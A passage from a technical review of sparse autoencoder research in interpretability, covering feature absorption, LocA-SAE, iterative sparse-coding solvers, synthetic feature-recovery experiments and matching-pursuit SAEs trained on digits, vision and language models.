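A solver can help if absorption is only partial. Suppose the specific atom includes only half of $g$, so it points along $s + 0.5g$. The exact code then has a coefficient of 1.118 for this atom and 0.5 for $g$. OMP finds both, while an encoder might leave out $g$. Partial absorption could explain some of the improvement that Sun and colleagues found with a fixed decoder.

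The encoder can have a larger effect during training. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that absorption disappears in toy models when the encoder and decoder share their weights. In the example with full absorption, shared weights would make $g$ score 1 on "short" and activate alongside $h$. This would worsen the reconstruction, so training would discourage the absorbing atom. Replacing the encoder after training is too late to have this effect.

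### LocA-SAE

Solving for every input separately is slow, so Sun and colleagues propose a compromise called LocA-SAE (Local Amortized SAE). It keeps one decoder but divides the latents into groups, each with its own encoder and limit on active latents.

The grouping depends on how varied a latent's inputs are. Take all the activations on which latent $j$ fires, scale each to length one, and let $\mu_j$ be their average. The angular variance is

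$$\mathrm{AVar}_j = 1 - \|\mu_j\|_2.$$

If all the inputs point in the same direction, $\mu_j$ has length one and the angular variance is zero. If they point in many different directions, they partly cancel and the angular variance approaches one. Sun and colleagues treat high values as a sign that a latent mixes several concepts.

The procedure, as Papernotes describes it, starts by training an ordinary SAE. It then sorts the SAE's latents by angular variance into eight groups, copies the original encoder's weights into the group encoders, and continues training. One setting allows 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 active latents in the eight groups, 26 in total. Latents compete only within their group, so a latent that fires strongly on many inputs can't push out latents in other groups.

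The limits may matter more than the separate encoders. Each latent in an ordinary SAE already has its own detector. If each group's encoder computes only the latents in that group, stacking the eight encoders gives a single linear map, and the main change is where the latents compete. LocA-SAE still computes its codes in one step, so it can't subtract one atom's contribution before scoring the next.

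Angular variance is also an imperfect sign of mixed concepts. A latent for plural nouns could represent only one concept and still have high angular variance, because plural nouns occur in many contexts and the rest of the activation differs each time.

Papernotes reports that on Pythia-160M, LocA-SAE had no dead latents, a splitting score of 0.013 and an absorption rate of 0.055, all better than ISTA achieved with the TopK SAE. Its normalised error was higher, at 0.427 compared with 0.087 for ISTA. On Gemma it again had no dead latents, but Vafaii and colleagues note that it scored below the standard SAE on the same probing tests, which measure how well latents identify known concepts.

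### Does the network use what the solver finds?

The main objection to stronger solvers is that they may find features the network never uses, because the network is unlikely to run an iterative search itself. According to Google DeepMind, this objection led Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic to choose SAEs in 2023.

A later layer first multiplies an activation by a weight matrix. In the earlier example, two atoms have an overlap of 0.6 and the input is 10 times the first. A neuron whose input weights match the second atom receives a signal of 6, even though that atom is absent, and the signal alone doesn't reveal its absence. A pursuit algorithm gives the second latent a value of zero. This is correct if the code should describe what earlier layers wrote into the activation, but it doesn't describe what this neuron receives.

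The objection is most serious for the concepts that Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe, which no linear readout can recover. If a solver finds such a concept, the next layer may be unable to read it reliably.

Smith replies that the dictionary still comes from an ordinary SAE. This supports the atoms' interpretability, but OMP can still select the wrong atoms for an input. In the earlier three-atom example, $c$ may be a direction that the network uses on other inputs, but OMP also selects it for an input made of $a$ and $b$.

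An ordinary SAE does not guarantee good atoms either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that, on synthetic data, SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance.

O'Neill and colleagues instead answer the objection by arguing that a single linear step is too restrictive for decoding activations, which are the product of many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. They also cite the higher interpretability scores of latents from a multilayer encoder, but that encoder learned its own dictionary, so the scores don't isolate the effect of better codes.

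Their argument shows that a network can compute complicated features, but not that later layers can separate those features again. Several layers together might do so. One layer could detect a strong feature and write a correction into the activation, and the next could then read a weaker feature with less interference. Whether language models do this is an empirical question. The simplicity of an SAE encoder doesn't settle it, because networks don't necessarily perform every computation they could.

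### Experiments that would test the objection

The most direct experiment would take inputs where the encoder and the solver select different latents, remove the contribution of a latent that only the solver selects, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the latent's label predicts. Lee and Heimersheim used a related method in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They shifted activations along SAE directions, measured the effect on next-token probabilities, and found that the effect depended on the SAE's sparsity.

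Removing a latent can change the output even if the network doesn't use that latent. In the three-atom example, OMP reconstructs $a + b$ as $1.333c + 0.533a$. Removing the contribution of $c$ leaves $0.533a$, which eliminates $b$ and nearly halves $a$. To test whether the network uses $c$, researchers would have to compare the resulting change in output with the effect of removing $c$ on inputs where both methods find it active, and with the effects of removing $a$ and $b$. They would also have to match the strength of the interventions, as Zhang and colleagues did.

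*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* uses gradient pursuit to approximate a direction linked to a model's refusals with two SAE atoms. It evaluates refusal directions by removing them from the model's activations and measuring how often the model still refuses harmful requests. Applying the same test to the two atoms that the encoder ranks highest would show which method better identifies the directions behind refusal.

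Researchers could also test whether the encoder's code or the solver's better predicts the activity of neurons in later layers. They could train a simple model on each code, using the same number of active latents. The two codes would need similar reconstruction errors, because the solver's code would have an advantage if it preserved more of the activation. If the solver's code still predicted the neurons better, that would be evidence that the network uses the distinctions in that code.

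The cleanest test would use a network whose internal variables are already known. Smith explored evaluating SAEs this way using Tracr, a tool that turns a small program into a transformer whose features correspond to the program's variables. The difficulty was compressing these models to make the variables overlap. A Tracr model does only one thing and gains little from superposition, and Smith concluded that it might be very hard to compress without changing its algorithm. Without overlap, an encoder has little interference to remove, and the test could not distinguish its codes from a solver's.

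## Does better inference recover the true features, or is the dictionary the limit?

On synthetic data, where researchers know which features produced each input, an iterative solver given the true dictionary recovers the features better than a one-step encoder. The solver usually gains little with a trained SAE's dictionary. The main evidence comes from O'Neill and colleagues and from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who have published two conflicting accounts of their own results.

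### Separating two kinds of error

To make synthetic data, a researcher chooses a true dictionary $A$, draws a sparse code $z$ for each input, and computes the input as $x = Az$. An SAE then trains on the inputs alone. If its codes don't match $z$, the encoder may be computing the wrong codes for good atoms, or the atoms may be wrong. These errors are hard to tell apart in a language model, where nobody knows $A$ or $z$. With synthetic data, the researcher can replace one part at a time with the correct one.

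| | One-step encoder | Iterative solver |
|---|---|---|
| True dictionary $A$ | Errors of inference only | Close to the best possible result |
| Learned dictionary $D$ | Both kinds of error | Mostly errors in the dictionary |

Let $M$ be the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of the codes. The SAE's shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$M_{A,\text{solver}} - M_{D,\text{encoder}} = \underbrace{(M_{A,\text{solver}} - M_{D,\text{solver}})}_{\text{dictionary}} + \underbrace{(M_{D,\text{solver}} - M_{D,\text{encoder}})}_{\text{inference}}.$$

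How much inference matters depends on the dictionary. A solver can be much better than an encoder when both use the true atoms, but no better when both use wrong ones.

Researchers can also check each part directly. They can test the dictionary by measuring the cosine similarity between its atoms and the true directions, and test the choice of atoms by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of active latents whose features are present, and recall is the share of present features whose latents are active.

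### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active on each input, and ran three experiments.

In one experiment, they trained encoders directly on the true codes, so the dictionary could not affect the results. They compared an ordinary SAE encoder with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have an extra hidden layer. The widest MLP reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. Since both learned from the same codes, the difference came from the encoders.

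They repeated this experiment with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, training on 500,000 inputs. The gap between the encoders was slightly larger. This run did not include ITO or a learned dictionary, so it can't show whether inference or the dictionary limits feature recovery at that scale.

In another experiment, they supplied the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the inputs with it. The MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and ITO, starting from the SAE's latents, scored highest.

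Even so, the MCC peaked at only about 0.75, possibly because eight dimensions are barely enough. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, recovering $k$ active features out of $m$ takes roughly $C k \ln(m/k)$ dimensions for some constant $C$. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that $C \approx 2$ fitted their own experiments, which gives about 10 dimensions for 3 active features out of 16. The formula is only a rough guide for such small numbers.

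The remaining experiment is closest to real use, because the methods also had to learn the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 1,024 inputs, tested on another 1,024 and repeated this five times. The SAE, the MLP and the SAE with ITO reached a similar MCC. Full sparse coding, which optimises each input's codes both during and after training, scored over 10% higher. Its dictionary was also about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE's.

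Sparse coding and ITO both optimise each test input's code by gradient descent. They differ mainly in their dictionaries, so the SAE's dictionary is the most likely reason that ITO did worse. ITO was the best method when it used the true atoms, but it had no clear advantage over the SAE's own encoder when both used the SAE's atoms.

O'Neill and colleagues caution that they may have underestimated ITO because they used plain gradient descent rather than a method such as matching pursuit. Their sparse coding was also basic, and both the codes and the dictionary improved considerably when they switched to a standard dictionary-learning program that solves the L1 problem more exactly, by least angle regression. But the program also used this solver during training, so we can't tell from this result how well the solver would work with an SAE's dictionary.

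Sparse coding also outperformed the SAE for nearly every combination of the numbers of features, dimensions and active features tested, especially where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. When the methods had to learn the dictionary from data in which some features were much more common and stronger than others, the MCC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Sparse coding still scored higher than the SAE, but by a smaller margin.

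### Testing on new combinations of features

O'Neill and colleagues drew their training and test inputs from the same distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues made the test harder by withholding some combinations of features from training, though each feature still appeared in the training data.

A small example shows why this is difficult for a one-step encoder. Let three atoms lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and suppose the training data contains features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A detector for feature 1 can then make no errors on the training data if it is perpendicular to atom 2 and suitably scaled. On the pair of 1 and 2 it returns exactly $z_1$, and on the pair of 2 and 3 it returns $-z_3$, which ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero.

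When features 1 and 3 occur together, the same detector returns $z_1 - z_3$. Suppose a user wants to know whether $z_1$ exceeds 0.5, and both features vary uniformly between 0 and 1. The detector's output exceeds 0.5 in only a quarter of the cases where $z_1$ does. A solver that has the three atoms avoids this problem because it computes each input's code from the atoms, regardless of which pairs occurred in training.

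A larger encoder doesn't necessarily help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE encoder in a three-feature setting like this one. The larger encoder recovered the features almost perfectly for the pairs in the training data, but it encoded inputs from the new pair as if they came from those pairs.

In the full experiments, they drew the true directions at random and gave each active feature a value between 0 and 1. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test set. They computed the MCC and also trained a simple classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5, then measured its accuracy on the withheld combinations.

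### Three encoders for one dictionary

To separate inference from the dictionary, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the decoder of each trained SAE and computed codes in three ways:

- with the SAE's own encoder
- with FISTA, starting from zero
- with FISTA, starting from the encoder's code

They compared these with FISTA on the true dictionary and with a method they call DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by alternating between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the atoms.

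All three ways of using the SAE's dictionary gave similar results, with an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4. DL-FISTA reached about 0.75 to 0.95 where dictionary learning worked well, and FISTA with the true dictionary was nearly perfect. Replacing the encoder also did not consistently improve the classifier's accuracy on the withheld combinations.

The L1 penalty had some effect. With 5,000 features and the best penalty, FISTA raised the MCC of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, compared with about 0.95 for the true dictionary. The better solver therefore closed roughly a fifth of the gap, and the dictionary accounted for the rest.

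### More features and more data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then checked whether the SAEs simply had too few dimensions, too many features or too little data.

The first experiment varied the number of dimensions for data with 50, 100 and 200 features. With the true dictionary, FISTA's recovery rose sharply to near perfect at about the number of dimensions that compressed sensing predicts. The SAEs also improved with more dimensions, but levelled off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5.

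Next they raised the number of features from 50 to 10,000, with 10 active at a time, and increased the dimensions according to the compressed-sensing formula. With the true dictionary, FISTA kept an MCC of at least 0.95 and an accuracy of about 0.97 on withheld combinations, so the inputs contain enough information to recover the codes even with 10,000 features. DL-FISTA did well with up to 500 features. At 500, its accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe trained directly on the activations. But with 10,000 features, its MCC fell to about 0.3.

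This decline may be partly due to a lack of data, since the team used 5,000 training inputs throughout. With 100 features, each one is active in about 500 of those inputs. That falls to about 10 inputs with 5,000 features and about 5 with 10,000. No method can learn a direction reliably from so few examples. SAEs for language models train on far more data. The sweep shows that good dictionaries are hard to learn from little data, but it doesn't rule out learning them for large numbers of features.

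The experiment on sample size supports this explanation for DL-FISTA. It used 100 features in 47 dimensions and varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 inputs. With 100 inputs, each feature is active only about 10 times. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 at that size to 0.98 with 1,000 inputs.

With more data, the ReLU and TopK SAEs improved only slightly, levelling off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45. The JumpReLU SAE got worse, with its MCC falling from about 0.45 to below 0.1. On the withheld combinations, classifiers trained on SAE codes were less accurate than the linear probe at every sample size. DL-FISTA reached an accuracy of 0.88 with 1,000 or more inputs, compared with 0.68 for the probe.

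### What was wrong with the dictionaries

The SAEs' atoms had the right lengths but the wrong directions. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.33 (an angle of about 71 degrees) to 0.93, depending on the type of SAE. Rescaling the atoms to length one, or giving them the true lengths, did not change the codes that FISTA found.

These SAEs may have learned poor dictionaries because they activated too many latents. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents on each input, although only 10 features were present, so their precision was only about 0.1. With that many latents active, an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well using almost any varied set of directions, so training does little to move it towards the true ones. The sparsity penalty during training was also very small. SAEs for language models typically activate a small fraction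 of their latents, so their dictionaries may be better than these.

TopK SAEs can't activate too many latents, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues name them as an exception. But the figures they report for TopK are hard to reconcile. In one place, the TopK decoder has an MCC of about 0.87 on withheld combinations, and its directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9 for every number of features. In another, TopK codes have an MCC of only 0.35 to 0.45 with 100 features, and neither the SAEs nor DL-FISTA find the right directions with 5,000 features.

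If the TopK dictionaries are as good as the higher figures suggest, the low scores of TopK codes must come mostly from the encoder. Its precision and recall were only about 0.5, so about half of the latents it chose were wrong. In that case, TopK SAEs would gain the most from a better solver, contrary to the team's general conclusion. This matters for language models because SAEs trained on them often use TopK or related designs.

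### Two accounts of the same work

In the abstract of their paper at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the encoder. They write that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources", and that solving for each input's code substantially improves performance on new combinations, even with a dictionary learned by an SAE.

They reach the opposite conclusion in the current preprint, dated 7 October 2026, where they identify the dictionary as the limiting factor and write that running FISTA on an SAE's dictionary "does not close the gap". Barin-Pacela and colleagues also identify the dictionary as the limiting factor in the abstract of a presentation with the same title, on the website of another 2026 conference, and in the summary that accompanies their code, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues,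 2026).

The proceedings came out before the current version of the preprint, and their abstract may be even older. ServiceNow's event listing, *Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), 2026*, gives 26 February as the submission date, about a month before the team first posted the preprint on 30 March. The team may therefore have changed its interpretation after submitting the paper, and the old abstract may have stayed in the proceedings.

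Full sparse coding does much better than an SAE, but it changes the dictionary as well as the inference, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the encoder. Overlooking this could easily lead to the earlier interpretation. The experiment with three encoders and one frozen dictionary avoids this problem and supports the later conclusion for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

The October preprint still contains traces of the earlier view. An appendix reports that replacing the encoder consistently improves on the SAEs' own codes, especially for withheld combinations, and closes part of the gap. The section on the number of dimensions calls the encoder the bottleneck. An improvement from 0.25 to 0.4 is consistent with both a real benefit from better inference and a much larger loss from the dictionary, so it doesn't support the claim that the amortisation gap dominates every other source of error.

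### Why better reconstruction may not recover the features

These results are compatible with the language-model experiments, in which OMP and gradient pursuit clearly improved reconstruction with the same dictionary. A solver can reduce the reconstruction error to zero without bringing the codes any closer to the true features.

Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular true features of length one, and each input is $\alpha f_1 + \beta f_2$ with non-negative $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Instead of these features, an SAE has learned the atoms

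$$m = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad p = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad q = \frac{f_2 - f_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, the input has the exact code

$$\alpha f_1 + \beta f_2 = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{\sqrt 2}\, m + \frac{\alpha - \beta}{\sqrt 2}\, p.$$

If $\beta$ is larger, $q$ replaces $p$. Every input therefore has a non-negative code that reconstructs it perfectly with at most two atoms, just as it does with the true dictionary. But no latent represents either feature. The latent for $m$ measures the total of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the latents for $p$ and $q$ measure how much one exceeds the other. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, these codes have an MCC of only 0.66.

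Suppose the SAE's encoder chooses the right latents for this dictionary but gives them half the correct values. The reconstruction is then half the input, which leaves 25% of the input's squared length unexplained. A solver doubles the values and reduces the error to zero. The MCC stays at 0.66, because doubling a latent's values on every input doesn't change its correlation with anything.

In this example, the solver changes only the activation values of the latents. When it also changes which latents are active, it can improve or worsen recovery.

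With the true dictionary, reconstruction and feature recovery are much more closely linked. If no two $k$-atom codes produce the same reconstruction, then a $k$-atom code with zero error must be the true code. This is why FISTA does so well with the true dictionary in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments. Lower error is good evidence of better feature recovery only to the extent that the dictionary is correct.

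Nobody can directly check whether better inference recovers a language model's true features. When OMP reduced the error of Mendoza-Smith's ordinary TopK SAE, it might have found the true features more accurately, or fitted the activations better with atoms that don't correspond to those features. We can't tell which from the size of the reduction.

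## How is an SAE trained with matching pursuit as its encoder, and what does it learn?

If the dictionary limits what a better solver can recover, researchers can train the dictionary with that solver already in place. They train the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) this way. Costa and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, and their longer paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), applies it to synthetic hierarchies and vision models.

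MP-SAE learns only a dictionary $D$ and an offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. To encode an activation, it subtracts the offset and runs non-negative matching pursuit for $T$ steps. The atoms also serve as the detectors, so MP-SAE has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE with the same number of atoms. Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error. It doesn't need an L1 penalty, because $T$ steps can activate at most $T$ latents.

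### How gradients pass through the selection

Training adjusts the atoms by gradient descent, but choosing the highest-scoring atom is a discrete operation. To see what happens, take two steps that pick $d_1$ and then $d_2$, with the offset already subtracted from $x$:

$$s_1 = d_1^\top x, \quad r_1 = x - s_1 d_1, \quad s_2 = d_2^\top r_1, \quad r_2 = r_1 - s_2 d_2, \quad \text{loss} = \|r_2\|^2.$$

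Once the two atoms are chosen, every quantity here is a smooth function of them. A very small change to the dictionary almost never changes which atom matching pursuit selects, so backpropagation can treat the choice as fixed and differentiate the rest. TopK SAEs handle their selection the same way.

For atoms of length one, gradient descent moves the two atoms in proportion to

$$\Delta d_2 \propto s_2\, r_2, \qquad \Delta d_1 \propto s_1\, r_2 + (d_1^\top r_2)\, x.$$

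The terms $s_1 r_2$ and $s_2 r_2$ move each atom towards the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction. The term $(d_1^\top r_2)\,x$ arises because $d_1$ also determines its own coefficient. If $d_1$ overlaps with $d_2$, the coefficient of $d_1$ may be too large once $d_2$ is in the code. The score $d_1^\top r_2$ is then negative, and the update turns $d_1$ away from $x$, which lowers the coefficient. The last atom has no such term because the final residual is perpendicular to it.

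In the earlier three-atom example, where $x = a + b$, matching pursuit picks $c$ and then $a$, leaving a residual of $(0,\,-0.256)$. The update turns $c$ towards $x$ but leaves $b$ unchanged because it was not chosen. If $x$ were the only training input, $c$ would gradually become an atom for the combination of $a$ and $b$. Other inputs may pull $c$ in other directions, but the gradient improves the chosen atoms and can't indicate that a different one should have been chosen.

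The gradient also doesn't account for ties between atoms. When two atoms have equal scores, the residual has the same length whichever is chosen, but a different direction, which can lead to different later choices. A tiny change in the dictionary can therefore switch which atom is chosen and make the final error jump.

An atom that is never selected gets no gradient, so in their vision experiments the team added a bonus of $10^{-5}$ to the score of any atom that had stayed inactive throughout a batch. The Kempner Institute's *Matching Pursuit SAE (MpSAE)*, the documentation for a software version, strongly recommends an auxiliary loss to revive unused atoms. The software can also hide a random set of atoms at each step so that others can be selected. The same library includes a variant, described in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit SAE (OMPSAE)*, that refits the coefficients of all the chosen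 atoms by non-negative least squares after each selection.

### When to stop

An MP-SAE can run a fixed number of steps, $T$, on every input or continue until the residual is small enough. Fixing $T$ sets L0 almost directly, although L0 can be lower than $T$ because matching pursuit may choose an atom more than once. With a residual threshold, complicated inputs get more atoms than simple ones, so L0 depends on the data.

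A threshold needs a second stopping condition, because the residual may never become small enough. In the synthetic experiments of *From Flat to Hierarchical*, encoding stopped when the residual was shorter than 0.05 or when the support stopped changing. David Chanin's post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* describes an implementation that also caps the number of steps. In Chanin's tests on Gemma-2-2B, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 raised the average L0 from about 85 to about 265.

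The two rules also respond differently to the length of an activation. Doubling $x$ doubles every score and every residual, so matching pursuit selects atoms in the same order. The support therefore stays the same with a fixed number of steps, but with a fixed threshold the longer activation often gets more atoms, even though it points in the same direction.

### Three properties of the encoder

Costa and colleagues carry over three results from the theory of matching pursuit:

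- After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen.
- The error never rises from one step to the next.
- As the number of steps grows, the reconstruction converges to the best one possible with any combination of atoms, which is the projection of $x$ onto the dictionary's span.

These results depend on conditions on atom length that an MP-SAE may not meet. According to *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, the original code starts with atoms of length one but doesn't keep them there during training. If an atom has length $\ell$ and score $s$, subtracting $s$ times the atom from the residual changes its score to $(1 - \ell^2)s$ and lowers the squared error by $s^2(2 - \ell^2)$. An atom of length 0.9 therefore keeps 19% of its score, so the residual is not perpendicular to it. The error still falls as long as $\ell$ is below $\sqrt 2$. In the vision experiments, the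 team limited the atoms to a length of at most one, which is enough to keep the error from rising.

A more serious problem is that Mallat and Zhang proved the convergence result for an algorithm that picks the atom with the largest absolute score, but MP-SAE picks the one with the largest signed score. As in the three-atom example, this rule can stall even when the atoms span the whole space. It does converge if every possible residual is at an angle of less than 90 degrees to at least one atom. A large dictionary whose atoms point in many directions probably meets this condition.

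### Changing L0 after training

Matching pursuit doesn't require a preset number of steps. The first ten steps of a 20-step run are identical to a ten-step run, and the next ten never increase the error. A user can therefore choose a new L0 for a trained MP-SAE, or keep selecting atoms until the reconstruction is good enough, without retraining.

A TopK SAE has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, two atoms overlap by 0.6 and the input is 10 times the first. If the atoms also serve as the detectors, a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ reconstructs the input perfectly. With $k = 2$, it also activates the second atom at its score of 6, which adds an error of length 6. The second step of matching pursuit would add nothing. A TopK SAE is trained to reconstruct the input from its $k$ largest latents together, and the loss doesn't penalise bad values in the latents below the cut-off.

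Costa and colleagues varied the number of active latents in SAEs trained on activations from DINOv2, a vision model. MP-SAE's error fell steadily as the number rose. TopK SAEs often got worse, particularly when the number was much larger than in training. ReLU SAEs levelled off because they had no more active latents to add. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same pattern on a small language model, but only for a fully trained MP-SAE. At earlier checkpoints, its error levelled off too, which is consistent with the guarantee.

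This flexibility comes from the algorithm, not the dictionary's training. Matching pursuit would be flexible in the same way with a TopK SAE's dictionary, and Lewis Smith used the same idea to plot a frontier from one dictionary with gradient pursuit. The guarantee does not mean that a dictionary trained with 10 steps is as good at 50 steps as one trained with 50.

### Conditional orthogonality

MP-SAE was designed to test an assumption behind ordinary SAEs, which is that the concepts in a neural network are nearly perpendicular to one another. This may not be true, but training a one-step encoder favours dictionaries whose atoms are all nearly perpendicular, because the encoder needs low overlap between them.

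*Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives punctuation marks as an example of a general concept with more specific ones below it, such as periods, question marks and commas. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites evidence from Park and colleagues that language models tend to represent a general concept and its special cases in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level can overlap.

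The paper calls this arrangement conditional orthogonality. Give each atom $i$ a level $\ell(i)$ in the hierarchy. The dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

$$d_i^\top d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j).$$

Atoms at the same level may overlap by any amount.

Suppose the atoms for "period" and "comma" overlap by 0.6 and are both perpendicular to the atom for "punctuation mark". An activation contains 10 units of "punctuation mark" and 5 of "period". The scores are 10 for "punctuation mark", 5 for "period" and 3 for "comma", although the activation contains no "comma". Matching pursuit picks "punctuation mark" first, which doesn't affect the other two scores. It then picks "period", and the score for "comma" falls to $3 - 0.6 \times 5 = 0$.

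The example assumes that training has found the right atoms. If the dictionary also contained a merged atom halfway between "punctuation mark" and "period", that atom would score 10.6 and matching pursuit would pick it first. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether MP-SAE learns separate or merged atoms.

### Synthetic hierarchies

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests this on a small tree of 20 concepts, adapted from the Matryoshka paper. Eleven concepts are at the top level, and three of these have three children each. Exactly one top-level concept is active on each input. If it has children, one of them is also active 60% of the time. On average, 1.36 concepts are active per input, and their strengths vary around 1.5.

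The team varied how much siblings overlapped and trained ReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAE dictionaries on 3 million inputs. It then compared the learned atoms' overlaps with the true overlaps, both within each level and between levels.

| Overlap between siblings | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Child atoms absorb their parents | Sometimes avoids absorption, but gives siblings negative overlaps | Exact recovery |
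| 0.3 | Absorption, with some sibling overlaps recovered | Inconsistent | Exact recovery |
| 0.6 | Absorption, with sibling overlaps partly recovered | Misses the sibling overlaps | Keeps the levels apart and recovers some sibling overlaps |
| 0.9 | Poor, with some similarity between children | Poor | Keeps the levels apart, but uses only one child per parent |

MP-SAE clearly did best up to an overlap of 0.3, but its encoder may not be the only reason. The activations had 20 dimensions, and there were 20 concepts. When siblings didn't overlap, all 20 directions were perpendicular, so an ordinary encoder with the right atoms would have had no interference. The absorption in the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs must have had another cause, most likely their limit on L0, since merging a parent with its child uses one fewer active latent.

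The other three types were trained to an average L0 of 1.36. MP-SAE had no such target and kept adding atoms until the residual was nearly zero, so merging concepts would have helped it much less. It was also the only SAE in the comparison whose encoder and decoder shared weights. In other toy models, sharing weights was enough to eliminate absorption. A fairer test would give an ordinary SAE shared weights and give every SAE the same limit on L0. MP-SAE's advantage also may not extend beyond toy data, since Chanin found more absorption in MP-SAEs than in ordinary SAEs on a language model.

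### Handwritten digits

Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAE and four one-step SAEs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) directly on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE had the best reconstruction at every sparsity level they tried. With 10 active latents, its reconstruction kept improving as they enlarged the dictionary, while that of the other SAEs levelled off.

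The atoms are images too, so we can easily see what they represent. Most of the ReLU SAE's atoms look like whole digits, while the JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs mostly learned pen strokes. MP-SAE learned both. The atoms it uses most often are strokes, but the ones with the largest average activations look like idealised digits.

MP-SAE tends to select whole-digit atoms in its early steps and stroke atoms later. In one example of a zero with an extra stroke inside it, the first two atoms reproduce the overall shape, and the remaining eight refine the outline. Costa and colleagues see this as a sign of hierarchy.

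Part of this order is built into the algorithm, since matching pursuit always starts with the atom that removes the most error. The gradient may explain why that atom is often a whole digit. If MP-SAE took only one step, each atom would move towards the inputs for which it is selected. This is a form of clustering, which produces typical digits when applied to images of digits. With more steps, the early atoms can still represent typical digits while later ones reconstruct what is left. An ordering from coarse to fine also differs from a hierarchy of concepts, in which a comma is a kind of punctuation mark, because a stroke is a part of a zero and not a kind of zero.

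### Vision models

The team then trained SAEs on the final-layer activations of four vision models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. Each dictionary had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions. Training made 50 passes through ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. For DINOv2, which produces about 261 activations per image, this amounts to about 17 billion training activations.

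MP-SAE explained more of the variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at similar sparsity on all four models. The results are presented as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. Only one SAE was trained for each combination of model and sparsity level, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Unlike the swaps described earlier, this comparison changes both the dictionary and the encoder, so it doesn't separate their effects.

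*From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that the additional variance may include features that one-step encoders can't extract. Each score is a linear function of the current residual, but the residual depends on the earlier choices, so the whole encoder is nonlinear. Better reconstruction is consistent with this explanation, but the paper acknowledges that it is only indirect evidence.

The paper also measures how varied the combinations of active latents are. It collects the codes of many inputs as the rows of a matrix $Z$, takes the eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z$, scales them to sum to one, and computes

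$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log \tilde\lambda_i\Big).$$

Ten latents have an effective rank of 1 if they always fire together in the same proportions, and 10 if they are equally active but never fire together. As L0 rose, effective rank grew steadily for MP-SAE but soon levelled off for the other SAEs, which kept reusing similar groups of latents. On the small language model, however, MP-SAE's effective rank rose and then fell.

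### Overlapping dictionaries, separate choices

The most distinctive result concerns the overlap between atoms. Both papers measure it with the Babel function, which is another name for Tropp's cumulative coherence:

$$\mu_1(m) = \max_{|S| = m}\; \max_{j \notin S}\; \sum_{i \in S} |d_i^\top d_j|.$$

$\mu_1(m)$ is the largest total overlap between one atom and any $m$ others. In the three-atom example, $c$ overlaps with $a$ by 0.8 and with $b$ by 0.96, so $\mu_1(2) = 1.76$. A dictionary of perpendicular atoms has $\mu_1(m) = 0$ for every $m$.

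The team computed this function for each whole dictionary and for only the atoms that were active together on an input. On MNIST, the vision models and the small language model, MP-SAE's whole dictionary had more overlap than those of the one-step SAEs, but the atoms it used together had less. Among the one-step SAEs on MNIST, those with more overlap on one measure also had more on the other, with the ReLU SAE highest on both and the TopK SAE lowest.

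The way matching pursuit scores atoms explains why MP-SAE rarely uses similar atoms together. After it picks $d_1$, the residual $r$ is perpendicular to $d_1$. If another atom $d_j$ overlaps with $d_1$ by $\rho$, only the part of $d_j$ that is perpendicular to $d_1$ can match the residual, and that part has length $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. Therefore

$$d_j^\top r \le \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\;\|r\|.$$

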